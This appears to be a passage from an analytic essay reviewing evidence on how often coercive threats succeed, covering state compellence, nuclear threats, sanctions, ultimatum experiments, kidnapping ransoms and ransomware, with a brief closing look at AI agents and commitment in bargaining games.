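Sechser's *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (2011) lists 210 episodes in which one state explicitly demanded a material change from another and threatened military force if the target refused. It excludes threats made during wars and threats against rebels or terrorists. The target met the main substance of the demands in 87 episodes (41.4%). Partial concessions don't count as successes.

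Blechman and Kaplan (1978), in *Force without War*, counted a much broader category of events, the 215 occasions between the Second World War and 1975 on which the United States used its armed forces for political ends without going to war. The forces typically appeared for a short time to persuade others to continue what they were doing or to stop (Simon 1979, *Book Review*). In a sample of 33 cases, Blechman and Kaplan judged roughly three quarters of the outcomes favourable to the United States after six months, but fewer than half after three years.

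Blechman later worked on a successor study of more than 100 American attempts at coercion between 1991 and 2018. The attempts failed as often as they succeeded, according to the Stimson Center's *Military Coercion and US Foreign Policy* (2020).

The U.S. Institute of Peace's *The United States and Coercive Diplomacy*, a book edited by Robert Art and Patrick Cronin, covers eight cases since the end of the Cold War in which the United States threatened force or used a limited amount of it. At a briefing in 2003 at the U.S. Institute of Peace, Art said that the policy had met its objective only 20% of the time. (No fraction of eight comes to exactly 20%, so he may have counted some confrontations as several attempts.)

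| Count | Period | Cases | What counts as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sechser | 1918–2001 | 210 compellent threats by any state | Target meets the main substance of the demands | 41.4% |
| Blechman and Kaplan | 1940s–1975 | 33 judged, out of 215 US uses of force short of war | Outcome is favourable to the US | About three quarters after six months, under half after three years |
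| Stimson Center | 1991–2018 | Over 100 US attempts at coercion | Target does the specific thing demanded | About half |
| Art's tally, from the U.S. Institute of Peace | About 1990–2003 | 8 US cases | US meets its policy objective | 20% |

### Why the rates differ

Much of the difference arises because some studies mix deterrent and compellent threats. Sechser counts only compellent ones, while the two American studies of force short of war count both. Brookings' *How the United States Can Use Force Short of War* (2020), a discussion with two of the successor study's authors, gives a success rate of 92% for protecting the territory of allies and 17% for changing a regime. A study with equal numbers of each would report about 55%, which is far from the rate for either kind.

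Sechser compares his figure with two studies of deterrent threats made on behalf of other states, which found success rates of 59% and 50%. He treats the comparison as tentative because states may make the two kinds of threat in different circumstances. But the comparison is consistent with the conclusion of *Force without War*, reviewed by Clifford (1979) in *Blowing on the Wind*, that displays of force are better at preventing change than at causing it.

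The success rate also depends on the size of the goal. Melanie Sisson, who co-wrote the successor study, explained at Brookings that she and her colleagues took American leaders' stated demands and asked only whether the target had met them. They did not ask whether the United States had made Haiti a democracy. Art asked whether the policy had met its objective, which is a harder test.

Researchers also disagree about how to classify cases in which the target gives in only after some bombing. Bratton (2005), in *When Is Coercion Successful?*, points out that one scholar calls the Gulf War of 1990–91 a failure of coercion, because Iraq did not leave Kuwait when threatened, while another calls it a success, because Iraq retreated without the coalition having to conquer the whole country. Kosovo in 1999 can also be classified either way, because Serbia withdrew after NATO bombed it but had first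 ignored a year of threats. In terms of the $10 case, Kosovo was a clash, and one side's giving way would be little comfort to either if clashing had already cost them $10 each.

Even people who share a definition can read the same events differently. At the 2003 briefing, Robert Gallucci, who had helped negotiate the 1994 nuclear agreement with North Korea, objected to the book treating it as a failure. He said the aim had been to stop North Korea's public nuclear programme, and that American officials had always assumed there would be some cheating.

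When there are few cases, a handful of such judgements can change the result. In *Costly Signals, Coercion, and the Use of Force in U.S. Foreign Policy*, Sechser examines the political scientist Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain's claim that American threats succeeded in 55% of 11 cases during the Cold War and only 25% of 8 cases afterwards. Sechser thinks three of the Cold War successes were doubtful. One was a supposed nuclear threat to China in 1953 that may never have reached the Chinese government. If those three are not counted as successes, the Cold War rate falls to 27%, about the same as the later rate.

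The 41.4% is also an average over very different periods. The busiest five years in Sechser's list are 1935 to 1939, when Germany and Japan were both threatening their neighbours. In *Compellence*, Dziubinski (2004) found that the success of compellent threats dropped quickly after the Second World War and stayed low until 2001, though states kept making them about as often as before.

### Whether nuclear weapons help

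In Sechser's data, states with nuclear weapons that threatened states without them got full compliance in 6 of 33 episodes, or 18.2%. All other threats succeeded in 81 of 177 episodes, or 45.8%. He thinks the challenger could plausibly have hinted at nuclear weapons in only one of the six successes, the Soviet threat against France during the Suez crisis of 1956.

In *Standoffs*, a chapter of their 2017 book on nuclear coercion, Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann conclude from more than 200 compellent threats that nuclear-armed states do no better than other states, even when they have nuclear superiority. They argue that using nuclear weapons would damage the challenger so much that nobody believes it would do so unless its own survival were at stake, which is rare when it is the one making demands. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, they counted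 a threat as successful only if the target complied without the challenger having to use force.

Kyle Beardsley and Victor Asal reached a different conclusion in 2009. They found that in international crises, nuclear-armed states were more likely to prevail when the opponent had no nuclear weapons. In a 2013 article, Matthew Kroenig studied 52 pairs of nuclear-armed opponents from about twenty crises. The side with the larger arsenal got what it wanted about half the time, and the side with the smaller one about one time in six.

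A state can win a crisis just by keeping what it had, so these studies partly measure deterrence. Of the 435 crises since 1918 in the dataset that Beardsley and Asal used, Sechser could match only 117 to a compellent threat on his own list, even with generous criteria. Both findings could therefore be right if nuclear weapons help a state keep what it has but not take what others have. Kroenig's 52 pairs are also less independent than 52 separate crises would be, because a crisis with several states on one side can supply several pairs.

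I lean towards the sceptics on the narrow question of whether nuclear weapons help a state extract concessions. *Force without War* offers some older support: it found no systematic relation between the US-Soviet strategic balance and whether American displays of force worked, according to Wallensteen's *Armed Forces are not only for War* (1982).

In the most recent count, *Compelling with the Bomb*, Downes and Glaser (2024) find that nuclear compellence succeeds about 30% of the time. They expect nuclear superiority to help mainly in crises where the parties had not taken each other's nuclear forces into account beforehand, because otherwise the weaker side would often have avoided the crisis. Nuclear weapons could therefore have a large effect without anyone making a threat, even if nuclear threats usually fail.

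### Economic sanctions

Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott compiled the best-known count of economic sanctions. Its 1990 edition covers 115 cases since the First World War and gives a success rate of 34% overall and 24% for sanctions imposed after 1973. They scored each case from 1 to 4 on how far the target did what the sender wanted and on how much the sanctions contributed, then multiplied the two scores and counted 9 or more as a success. A partial concession could therefore count if the sanctions had played a real part in it.

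In 1997 Robert Pape reviewed the 40 successes counted by Hufbauer and his colleagues and accepted five, about 4% of their 115 cases. He argued that military force had settled 18 of the others. In 8 he found no evidence that the target had made the concession, 6 were trade disputes or otherwise not proper sanctions, and 3 were impossible to judge. Pape counted a success only if sanctions were the best explanation of the concession. Hufbauer and his colleagues required only that sanctions had helped, and governments often combine sanctions with other pressure.

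The two answers lead to opposite advice. Suppose a failed sanction costs Alice and Bob 50 cents each, leaving them with $4.50 apiece instead of $5. Demanding $8 then breaks even if 14% of targets give in. The Hufbauer count is well above that, and Pape's is well below it.

Both counts deal mainly with sanctions that a government imposed. The Threat and Imposition of Sanctions data, which Clifton Morgan, Navin Bapat and Valentin Krustev presented in 2009, also include threats that governments never carried out. The first version had 888 cases from 1971 to 2000, and a later one covers 1945 to 2005. The data record the outcome of a threat separately from the outcome of any sanctions that followed. Researchers who use these data generally find that threats win concessions more often than imposed sanctions do.

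Studies that count threats should find a higher success rate than studies of imposed sanctions alone. A target that is willing to concede will usually do so before the sanctions start, so governments mostly impose sanctions on targets that have already refused once. Suppose governments threaten sanctions 100 times. Forty targets concede at once, 25 threats are quietly dropped, and sanctions are imposed on the other 35 targets, of which 10 give in. The success rate is then 29% for imposed sanctions and 50% for all threats.

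### The threats nobody makes

The same kind of sorting happens before anyone makes a threat. If Alice is sure Bob will refuse, she has little reason to threaten him, and if Bob is sure she can force him to give in, he may give in before she asks. Datasets of threats leave out both cases.

Suppose Alice deals with 100 counterparts and can see that some are sure to yield and others are sure to refuse. Those sure to yield offer her $8 unprompted, and she splits fairly with those sure to refuse. She threatens only the 30 she is unsure about, and 12 of them give in. When one refuses, she can back down, at the cost of a dollar, and take $4.

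| | If most people yield | If few people yield |
|---|---|---|
| Yield without a threat | 60 | 5 |
| Yield when threatened | 12 | 12 |
| Refuse when threatened | 18 | 18 |
| Would refuse, so Alice never threatens them | 10 | 65 |
| Success rate of recorded threats | 40% | 40% |
| Share who would yield to a demand for $8 | 72% | 17% |

The success rate of recorded threats is the same in both columns, and close to Sechser's 41.4%. But if Alice had to commit to $8 against everyone before knowing whom she would meet, she would average $5.76 in the first case and $1.36 in the second. Committing early is a good idea in the first case and a terrible one in the second, but she can't tell from the success rate which case she is in.

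Selection can also reverse the apparent effect of a cause. Sechser cites James Fearon's work on states that threaten war to protect an ally. A formal alliance prevents many attacks because would-be attackers know about it in advance. Those who go ahead anyway are unusually determined, so alliances can be associated with failed threats.

The records also leave out some threats that were made. Sechser notes that the standard datasets on disputes and crises may overlook some of the most successful threats, because the target complied immediately and no crisis followed. His own list includes some of these, but it probably contains few private threats, since more than 90% of its cases have a contemporary public news source. *The Cost-Capitulation Paradox*, a Stanford dissertation, used more than 124,000 archival documents to catalogue every compellent threat and mobilisation by American presidents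 since 1970. Archives should help identify threats that newspapers missed, but not cases where no threat was made because none was needed.

There is also a bias in the other direction. Some governments make demands they want the target to reject, so that they have an excuse for war, as Austria did with Serbia in July 1914. Sechser keeps such threats in his data because the target often can't tell at the time that they are insincere. Including them makes the overall success rate lower than the rate for sincere demands.

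### Why strong challengers fail

In 163 of Sechser's 210 episodes, the challenger spent more on its military than the target did. These stronger challengers succeeded 36.2% of the time, compared with 59.6% for weaker ones. This is surprising if military strength makes a threat more frightening.

Selection may explain part of this, if states that are easily frightened by a strong neighbour accommodate it before it threatens them. A weak state also probably won't threaten a strong one unless it has some special reason to expect success. Sechser (2010), in *Goliath's Curse*, proposes another reason, which is that a target that yields to a strong state shows it can be pushed around, and the strong state is able to come back with more demands.

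Suppose Alice and Bob are dividing $10, Alice demands $8, and they will have another $10 to divide later. If Bob refuses, he gets nothing now but expects a fair $5 next time. If Alice is strong, he expects her to demand $8 again after he yields, so he would get $2 + $2 = $4 by yielding. That is less than $5, so he refuses. If Alice is weak and could never repeat the demand, he would get $2 + $5 = $7 by yielding, so he yields.

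Alice and Bob could still agree despite Alice's strength. She could demand slightly less than $7 today, leaving Bob with slightly more than $5 in all. According to the abstract of *Goliath's Curse*, a challenger state can likewise offset the target's fear by asking for less or by offering something in return. Sechser claims that strong challengers have trouble finding out how much less to ask for.

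Alice can't observe how much Bob fears a second demand, and he has an incentive to exaggerate his fear to get better terms. Suppose she thinks it 90% likely that he isn't worried about future demands. Demanding $8 then looks worth $7.20 to her, more than the $7 or so she could be sure of. If half of her targets are in fact worried, half of her demands will fail.

*A Bargaining Theory*, a later chapter by Sechser, discusses Finland's talks with the Soviet Union in 1939. The Soviet government wanted territory near Leningrad and offered Finland a larger but less valuable area in exchange, the kind of side payment he has in mind. The talks failed in November after several weeks. Many Finns believed that the first concession would lead to others. The Soviet Union then attacked, and Finland lost more land than the Soviet Union had first demanded. However, the Finns' fear was reasonable. Estonia,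 Latvia and Lithuania accepted Soviet demands for military bases that autumn, and the Soviet Union annexed all three the following summer.

Some other researchers think threats fail because strong states ask for too much, such as a change of regime. Chamberlain thinks that using force now requires so little sacrifice from the United States that threatening it no longer shows determination. Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, estimates that strong states' threats succeed about a third of the time, and argues that targets often expect to suffer whether they comply or not. A government that believes the United States will overthrow it anyway gains nothing by handing over its weapons programme. This is close to Sechser's argument, except that the target fears punishment over the present dispute, even without a second demand. *The Cost-Capitulation Paradox* casts doubt on theories about both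 reputation and assurances, so the question is not settled.

If Sechser is right, the poor record of strong states is less reassuring about AI systems than it looks. On his account, one of the main reasons strong states' threats fail is that these states can't convincingly promise to stop at one demand. An AI system that could bind itself to a demand for $8 might also be able to bind itself never to make another. Bob would then yield, because he would end up with $7 in total by yielding and only $5 by refusing.

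### Comparison with the break-even rate

Taken at face value, these rates count against committing early. If a clash leaves the demander with nothing and 41.4% of counterparts yield, a binding demand for $8 brings $3.31 on average, while a fair split brings $5. No other demand would beat the fair split at that rate, because even a demand for the whole $10 has to succeed half the time to match it. The rate for weaker challengers, 59.6%, is also below the 62.5% that a demand for $8 needs.

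However, a state that makes a threat has usually not bound itself to carry it out. Suppose again that Alice can back down when Bob refuses, and that this costs her only a dollar. The break-even success rate for demanding $8 falls from 62.5% to 25%. At 41.4%, she averages $5.66, so the threat is worth making. With the same chance of success, a threat can be a reasonable gamble for a government that can withdraw it but a foolish one for an agent that can't. This may be why the low success rates that Dziubinski found after 1945 didn't deter states.

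The fair split may also be the wrong alternative to compare with a binding demand, because a state that wants a province it doesn't own gets none of it by staying quiet. If Alice would get only $2 without the demand, demanding $8 breaks even when it succeeds 25% of the time, and Sechser's rate is again high enough. If she loses $10 in a clash, the rate is too low, and she loses about $2.55 on average.

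Binding commitments might also succeed more often than ordinary threats, because the target can't hope that the challenger is bluffing. Some evidence suggests that firmer threats work better. Threats in Sechser's data succeeded 50% of the time when the challenger mobilised troops or otherwise showed force, and 12.5% when it didn't. The Stimson Center reports that moving forces into the region from outside made American coercion significantly more likely to work, probably because it put American lives and equipment at risk. Clifford reports that Blechman and Kaplan also found that firmer commitments went with better outcomes, and that they advised against using force to bluff. But a government that expects to succeed may be more willing to send troops. It can also withdraw them, and none of these studies included a challenger that couldn't change its mind.

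On the other hand, the challengers in these datasets chose their targets. In 85% of the 242 challenger-target pairs in Sechser's data, the target was a minor power. An agent that commits before it knows whom it will face can't pick out weak or frightened targets, which is one reason to expect it to do worse than these challengers did.

The datasets of threats also leave out the kind of state behaviour that most resembles throwing away the steering wheel. Sechser excludes cases in which a state first seizes what it wants and then dares the other side to take it back, because the target can comply by doing nothing. In 1996, for example, Greece and Turkey took turns planting flags on an uninhabited island. In a 2017 article, the political scientist Dan Altman counted 112 cases between 1918 and 2016 in which a state took territory this way, and only 13 public threats that got a state to hand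 territory over. He was counting successes, so these numbers don't give a success rate. But they suggest that when states gain territory without a full-scale war of conquest, they mostly do it by acting first and leaving the other side to accept the loss or fight. Sometimes the other side fights, as Britain did after Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in 1982.

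## How often ransom demands and laboratory ultimatums succeed

States pick their targets, so their success rates are a poor guide to how a stranger would answer a demand for $8. Laboratory experiments avoid this problem because the experimenter pairs people at random and requires one person in each pair to make a proposal. But the sums are usually small, whereas kidnappers and ransomware gangs demand much more and their victims have more to lose.

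### Ultimatums for small and large sums

Economists have run the ultimatum game for real money since 1982. *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003) combines 75 results from 37 papers. The median sum to be divided was $10. Proposers offered 40.4% of the sum on average, and responders rejected 16.2% of offers.

In the $10 case, the average proposer asks for $5.96. If responders accept 83.8% of the time, that demand earns $4.99 on average, almost exactly what an equal split would have brought. Yudkowsky's rule accepts a demand for $6 at nearly the same rate, just under 83% of the time. The match is partly luck, because the 16.2% rejection rate covers both generous and stingy offers. Responders reject stingy offers much more often, so a proposer who asks for $6 probably gets it more than 84% of the time. Experienced proposers also offer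 less than beginners, perhaps because they learn that asking for slightly more than half is fairly safe.

Colin Camerer reviewed these experiments in 2003 and concluded that people turn down offers below 20% about half the time. At that rate, demanding $8 of the $10 yields about $4 on average. The responders are usually anonymous and play once, so they give up the money with no hope of a better offer later. This is good evidence that many ordinary people are refusers, at least when refusing costs them $2.

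Among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon, however, proposers offered only 26% of the stake on average, and responders rejected just one of 21 offers. A proposer who committed early to a low offer would have done well there.

People also reject offers less often when the sum at stake is larger, according to Oosterbeek and colleagues. Raising an average-sized sum by about half reduced rejections as much as offering the responder one more percentage point of it. Lisa Cameron ran the game in Indonesia with sums up to about three times participants' monthly spending, and also found that responders became more willing to accept a given percentage as the sum grew.

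In a study published in 2011, Steffen Andersen and colleagues raised the stakes further in north-east India. Their largest sum, 20,000 rupees, was worth about 1,600 hours of work to the participants. They worded the instructions to encourage low offers, because otherwise they would have had too few to study. The rejection rate approached zero as the sum grew. If only 5% of responders refuse a demand for 80% of the money, the proposer gets 76% of it on average, against 50% from an equal split.

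People seem to refuse ultimatums as long as refusing costs them little money. The bargains that worried Kokotajlo would be over very large stakes, so the familiar result that half of people reject an offer of $2 in laboratory ultimatums is weaker evidence against commitment races than it looks.

### Demands the proposer could not help making

An experiment that Armin Falk, Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher published in 2003 used the same division as the $10 case. The proposer could either keep 8 points and offer 2, or choose one alternative, which the experimenters varied.

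| The proposer's alternative to 8 for itself and 2 for the responder | Responders who refused the 2 | Proposer's average from asking for 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 each | 44% | 4.5 |
| 2 for itself, 8 for the responder | 27% | 5.8 |
| No alternative | 18% | 6.6 |
| 10 for itself, nothing for the responder | 9% | 7.3 |

Demanding 8 earns less on average than the 5 from an equal split only in the first row, where the proposer could have made a fair offer instead. Sally Blount found something similar in 1995, when she asked responders for the least they would accept out of $10. Their average minimum was $2.91 when the other player chose the division and $1.20 when a random device did.

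This is a problem for the first objection, because many people are much more forgiving of a demander who has no choice, and an early committer can truthfully tell Bob that it no longer has one. However, the experimenters removed the choice in these studies, whereas an early committer gives up its own. Samin's driver distinguishes between a natural boulder and one that somebody pushed, and people might make the same distinction.

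There is some evidence that people often fail to hold someone responsible for an unfair decision made by a delegate. A 2012 experiment by Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher let people hand the choice between a fair and an unfair division to somebody else. When the delegate chose the unfair division, the victims mostly punished the delegate and largely spared the person who had handed over the choice. Sending a representative with no authority to negotiate may therefore work better on people than it would on Yudkowsky's refuser.

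### Fixing a minimum, and choosing not to know

In some ultimatum experiments, responders make a small commitment by writing down the smallest offer they will take before they learn what the proposer has offered. Oosterbeek and colleagues found that the rejection rate is about 13 percentage points higher in these experiments than when people respond to an actual offer. If 70% of people would take $2 of $10 on the spot, demanding the other $8 earns $5.60 on average. If only 57% would take it under a minimum they had set beforehand, the same demand earns $4.56.

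A responder's secret minimum can't deter a proposer. In a 2007 study, Anders Poulsen and Jonathan Tan let proposers see the responder's minimum for free before making an offer. In theory, a responder should then demand nearly everything, because a proposer who has looked can only agree or get nothing. More proposers looked as the rounds went on, but most of those who looked refused to give away more than half and offered greedy responders nothing. More bargains failed than in the ordinary game, and the responder's advantage from committing first largely disappeared because proposers were also willing to refuse.

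Julian Conrads and Bernd Irlenbusch tested Schelling's idea that ignorance can be a strength. Their proposers chose between two offers, one of which was always better for the proposer. Chance determined whether that offer was also good for the responder, who always knew. When the proposer didn't know, responders accepted almost every offer, including those that were bad for them. When the proposer did know, responders were more likely to reject the bad ones.

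Poulsen and Tan's proposers looked at information that narrowed their options, and Conrads and Irlenbusch's proposers did better without information that would have made them look guilty. Both results support DiGiovanni's claim that a bargainer can have good reasons not to look at information. However, both experiments used small sums, and neither let the two sides race to commit themselves.

### Kidnapping: governments that pay and governments that refuse

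The United States and Britain have long refused to pay ransoms to terrorists, while several continental European governments reportedly pay. If refusing to pay deters kidnappers, we would expect them to avoid Americans and Britons.

In *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, Brandt, George and Sandler (2016) compared three groups of countries: the United States and Britain, the rest of the European Union, and ten countries with a reputation for paying. Their statistical model of monthly kidnappings allows the underlying rate to jump at unknown dates. Between 2001 and 2013, kidnappers' successes in negotiation encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings, depending on the group of countries. From 1978 to 2013, the figure was 26% to 57%.

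By contrast, New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017) found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and the number of its citizens taken hostage. It covers 1,185 Westerners whom terrorists, militants and pirates captured between 2001 and 2016. Americans were the largest group, with 225, followed by 148 Italians, 143 French and 137 Britons.

It did find that what happened after capture differed widely by nationality. Jihadist groups freed 81% of their hostages from the European Union (excluding Britain), 33% of the Britons and 25% of the Americans. Captors murdered 90 hostages, including 41 Americans and 14 Britons. After a failed rescue in 2010, France resolved to pay less and attempt more rescues, and 12 of the 16 French deaths in the database came after that decision.

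A rough calculation suggests that refusing to pay leaves more people captive or dead than paying does. Suppose jihadists take 100 hostages from a country that refuses, and free 25, leaving 75 captive or dead. If the country paid instead, and this led to 87% more kidnappings, which is Brandt and colleagues' highest estimate, they would take 187. At the European rate they would keep or kill 19% of these, or about 36 people. Refusing would save people overall only if it left fewer than about 36% of hostages unfreed.

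The calculation probably overstates the harm done by refusing to pay, because jihadists had other reasons to kill Americans. Brian Jenkins's *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?* (2018), a review for the research organisation RAND, makes this point and cites a study by Seth Loertscher and Daniel Milton in which jihadist captors murdered 32% of their British hostages, while other kidnappers murdered 6%. The calculation also leaves out what kidnappers do with the money. Jenkins thinks denying them funds is a good reason to refuse even if refusal deters nobody.

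### Why the kidnapping studies disagree

Brandt and colleagues study what happens after kidnappers win concessions, while New America compares how many citizens each country has lost. New America's comparison is hard to interpret without knowing how many people from each country were at risk. If one country has 10,000 citizens working in dangerous places and loses 20, and another has 4,000 and loses 16, the first has lost more people but at half the rate. Nobody has a good count of how many Americans or Italians were within reach of kidnappers, and Americans are nearly everywhere.

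The first comparison is also weak, because kidnappings can rise after a payment even if the payment didn't cause the increase. A group that is growing stronger will take more hostages and extract more ransoms. Jenkins adds that many kidnappings after 2001 took place in former French North Africa, where Europeans were easier to find.

Both studies could be right if ransoms encourage kidnapping in general. Loertscher and Milton found that kidnappers mostly seize whoever is available and that nationality matters mainly afterwards. In that case, a French ransom would put Americans at risk too, and an American refusal would protect the French about as much as it protects Americans. Comparing nationalities would show no deterrence even if refusal had prevented many kidnappings.

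Jenkins gives three reasons why refusal might not deter: kidnappers may not know the policy, may not believe it, or may not care. He is sceptical of deterrence overall, though he accepts that Brandt and colleagues may be right that there would have been more kidnappings without the policy. Disbelief is reasonable, given how often refusers have paid. He reports these shares of cases in which the kidnappers got some concession, from Brandt and colleagues' data:

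| Nationality of the hostages | 1978–2000 | 2001–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| American | 23.1% | 10.7% |
| British | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| European Union without Britain | 18.8% | 21.1% |
| Ten countries reputed to pay | 20.2% | 23.8% |

Before 2001, kidnappers won concessions for American hostages more often than for citizens of countries known to pay. These concessions include ones made by other governments and the secret American arms sales to Iran in the 1980s, during which captors in Lebanon released hostages one at a time and seized new ones. In 1971 guerrillas in Uruguay released the British ambassador after eight months, and people took this as evidence that refusing concessions worked. In 2002 a newspaper reported that somebody had secretly paid £42,000 for his release.

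Even since 2001, the difference in success rates has been only between about one in ten and one in four. A kidnapper choosing between nationalities should prefer hostages from the group with the higher rate, but one in ten may be enough for someone with poor alternatives. Uruguay's guerrillas needed about thirty bank robberies to raise $1 million, which Argentina's could raise with a single kidnapping. If the two crimes had the same costs and risks, kidnapping would raise more on average as long as more than one in thirty succeeded.

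The cases Jenkins describes suggest that giving in to kidnappers encourages more demands. Brazil released 15 prisoners in exchange for the American ambassador in 1969, then 40 for the German ambassador and 70 for the Swiss ambassador the following year. When Argentina's government refused to give in, guerrillas turned to companies, and the ransoms rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions.

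Kidnapping ended in most of these countries when the state destroyed the groups, sometimes with great brutality. In the United States, kidnapping for ransom is rare even though families routinely pay, because the police usually catch the kidnappers. This suggests that punishment by outsiders does more to prevent kidnapping than refusal by victims.

### Ransomware

Ransomware gangs break into an organisation's computers and encrypt its data, steal it, or both. They then demand money for a key that unlocks the data or a promise not to publish it. Ransomware produces more recorded demands than any other kind of extortion, but most of the figures come from companies with a commercial interest in the subject.

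Coveware negotiates with gangs on behalf of victims and counts how many of its own clients pay. It belongs to Veeam, which sells backup software, and both gain if customers believe they can recover without paying. Chainalysis sells tools for tracing cryptocurrency and estimates payments from public transaction records. Sophos sells security products and surveys organisations that have suffered attacks. SecurityWeek's *Ransomware Payments Dropped in Q3 2025*, Veeam's *Cyber Extortion Review*, Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026), Help Net Security's *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (2026) and Sophos (2026) give these rates:

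| Who counted | Period | Which victims | Share that paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coveware | Third quarter of 2025 | Its clients | 23% |
| Coveware | Fourth quarter of 2025 | Its clients | 20% |
| Coveware | Second quarter of 2026 | Clients facing data theft only | 15% |
| Coveware | Third quarter of 2026 | Its clients | Under 25% |
| Chainalysis | 2025 | Victims it could estimate | 28% |
| Sophos | 2026 survey | Organisations whose data the attackers encrypted | 48% |

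The gap between 15% and 48% arises partly because Sophos counts only organisations whose data the gang managed to lock, which have the strongest reason to pay. They can also test a decryption key on a few files, whereas victims who pay to have stolen data deleted cannot check that the thieves have done so. When police broke into the LockBit gang's systems in 2024, they found data that victims had paid it to delete. Infosecurity Magazine's *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks* (2026) describes a South African company that paid a gang to delete stolen data, after which the gang began to extort the company's clients. Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) argues more generally that such payments do not work.

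The share of ransomware victims who pay has clearly fallen. Coveware's seven annual averages start at 77% and end at 24%. Chainalysis's figures fell from 79% in 2022 to 64% in 2024 and below 29% in 2025, according to Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*. The drop from 2024 to 2025 looks suspicious because Coveware's quarterly figures were already 25% to 35% in 2024. Much of it could come from a change in how many victims the gangs claim. Infosecurity Magazine reports that gangs claimed 2,627 attacks in the third quarter of 2026, of which victims had confirmed only 247.

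Victims who still pay often pay a lot. The average payment Coveware reported for the third quarter of 2026 was just over $1 million, and the median was $400,000. Sophos's survey of large companies found a median payment of $1.54 million (Help Net Security, *Enterprise ransom demands nearly double with median hitting $2 million*, 2026). One in five of the companies that disclosed both the demand and the payment paid more than the attackers first asked for.

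The US Treasury's financial crimes unit, which collects reports from banks, counted about $1.1 billion in ransomware payments in 2023 and $734 million in 2024. Chainalysis, which has a commercial interest in the subject and works from different records, reported about $1.25 billion and $814 million. Both sources show a drop of about a third. The total barely changed in 2025, although gangs claimed 50% more attacks.

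Gangs listed a record 2,830 victims on their websites in the third quarter of 2026, but they mostly list victims who haven't paid, so the record could reflect more refusals rather than more attacks. Out of 1,000 attacks, they would list 230 victims if 77% paid and 760 if 24% paid. The record therefore doesn't by itself show that refusal has failed to deter attacks. Other signs do suggest that the business is growing, such as the rise in active groups from 91 to 117 in one quarter.

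The gangs keep going despite low payment rates because attacks cost them little compared with the ransoms. If an attack costs $10,000 and a paying victim pays $400,000, the gang makes money when more than one victim in forty pays. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) describes how the gang CL0P reportedly used an undisclosed software flaw worth a few hundred thousand dollars to steal data from more than 100 organisations in 2021. About a quarter paid, which probably brought CL0P tens of millions of dollars. It has repeated the method four times since, although Coveware thinks such campaigns are becoming less effective. If AI tools are making attacks cheaper, as Infosecurity Magazine suggests, the break-even payment rate will fall further.

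The 62.5% break-even rate doesn't apply to these gangs, because they don't give up a fair split by making a demand, just as a state doesn't when it demands a province it doesn't own.

### Banning payment

A ban on ransom payments publicly commits everyone it covers to refusing. Italy and Colombia both once outlawed ransoms for kidnapping. Jenkins found little apparent effect, and he warns that bans may drive negotiations underground and make criminals of the victims' families.

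North Carolina barred its public bodies from paying ransomware demands in 2021, and Florida did the same in 2022. In 2024 a gang attacked Florida's health department and published its data when it wasn't paid. One attack can't show whether the law prevented others. But across the places Sophos surveyed, 72% of state and local governments whose data the attackers encrypted had paid, the highest rate of any sector. A gang that knows this average but not each state's law will keep attacking local governments, including those barred by law from paying.

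Britain already bars central government departments from paying ransoms. After a public consultation, the government said in July 2025 that it would extend the ban to all public bodies and to operators of critical infrastructure, and would make other organisations tell the authorities before paying. The wider ban needs legislation. Its supporters expect gangs to stop targeting British hospitals and councils. For that to happen, gangs must know which country a victim is in, believe the ban will hold even when a hospital can't treat patients, and choose their targets accordingly.

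### Who can tell a refuser from a payer

Refusal is common in all these settings, but it can be damaging. When the Berlin state government refused to pay a gang 30 bitcoins in 2026, the gang published more than five terabytes of stolen data, including citizens' personal information. Veeam describes two casino companies that gangs attacked within days of each other in 2023. One reportedly paid $15 million, and the other refused and lost an estimated $100 million.

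However, many of the victims who refuse ransomware gangs aren't refusers in the sense of the first objection. About two thirds of large companies with encrypted data used backups to help restore it. An organisation with good backups, or one that doesn't believe the thieves will delete anything, may refuse because paying isn't worth the money, and a yielder would do the same. The falling payment rate therefore shows mainly that the gangs' threats have become weaker and their promises less believable, not that three quarters of organisations would turn down a demand when giving in was the better option. Laboratory responders who reject $2 are better evidence of that kind of refusal, but they become rare when the stakes are high.

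True refusers may still be attacked because criminals can learn who they are too late. A gang that searches the internet for a particular faulty device often learns who owns it only after breaking in, and a kidnapper may learn a hostage's nationality only after the kidnapping. By then the difficult and risky part of the crime is over, and making the demand takes almost no effort. In the basic $10 case, Bob can gain by refusing even if most demanders don't notice his policy, but criminals who don't check their targets before attacking can't notice it in time.

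## How AI systems behave when they can commit, threaten or be threatened

No published experiment seems to have had AI agents run a commitment race. Such an experiment would give two agents a sum to divide and let each bind itself at any time and choose whether to look at what the other had done. Existing experiments include only some of these features.

Theorists have already written suitable rules for commitment games, in which each player first makes a commitment and then acts. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) describes a version in which players may decline to commit, or may make a commitment that depends on the other player's. Two players in a prisoner's dilemma can then settle on cooperating, because each has committed to cooperate if the other does. However, each has to reveal its strategy or source code, which may be impractical.

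Other researchers test models on games where commitment would matter, without letting the models commit. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) includes Chicken, a second version of Chicken with a worse crash, and a game in which two players claim shares of 100 tokens and get nothing if their claims add up to more than 100. Its title states its main finding. In both versions of Chicken, the players choose at the same moment, so neither can commit first.

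### Sellers who accept almost nothing

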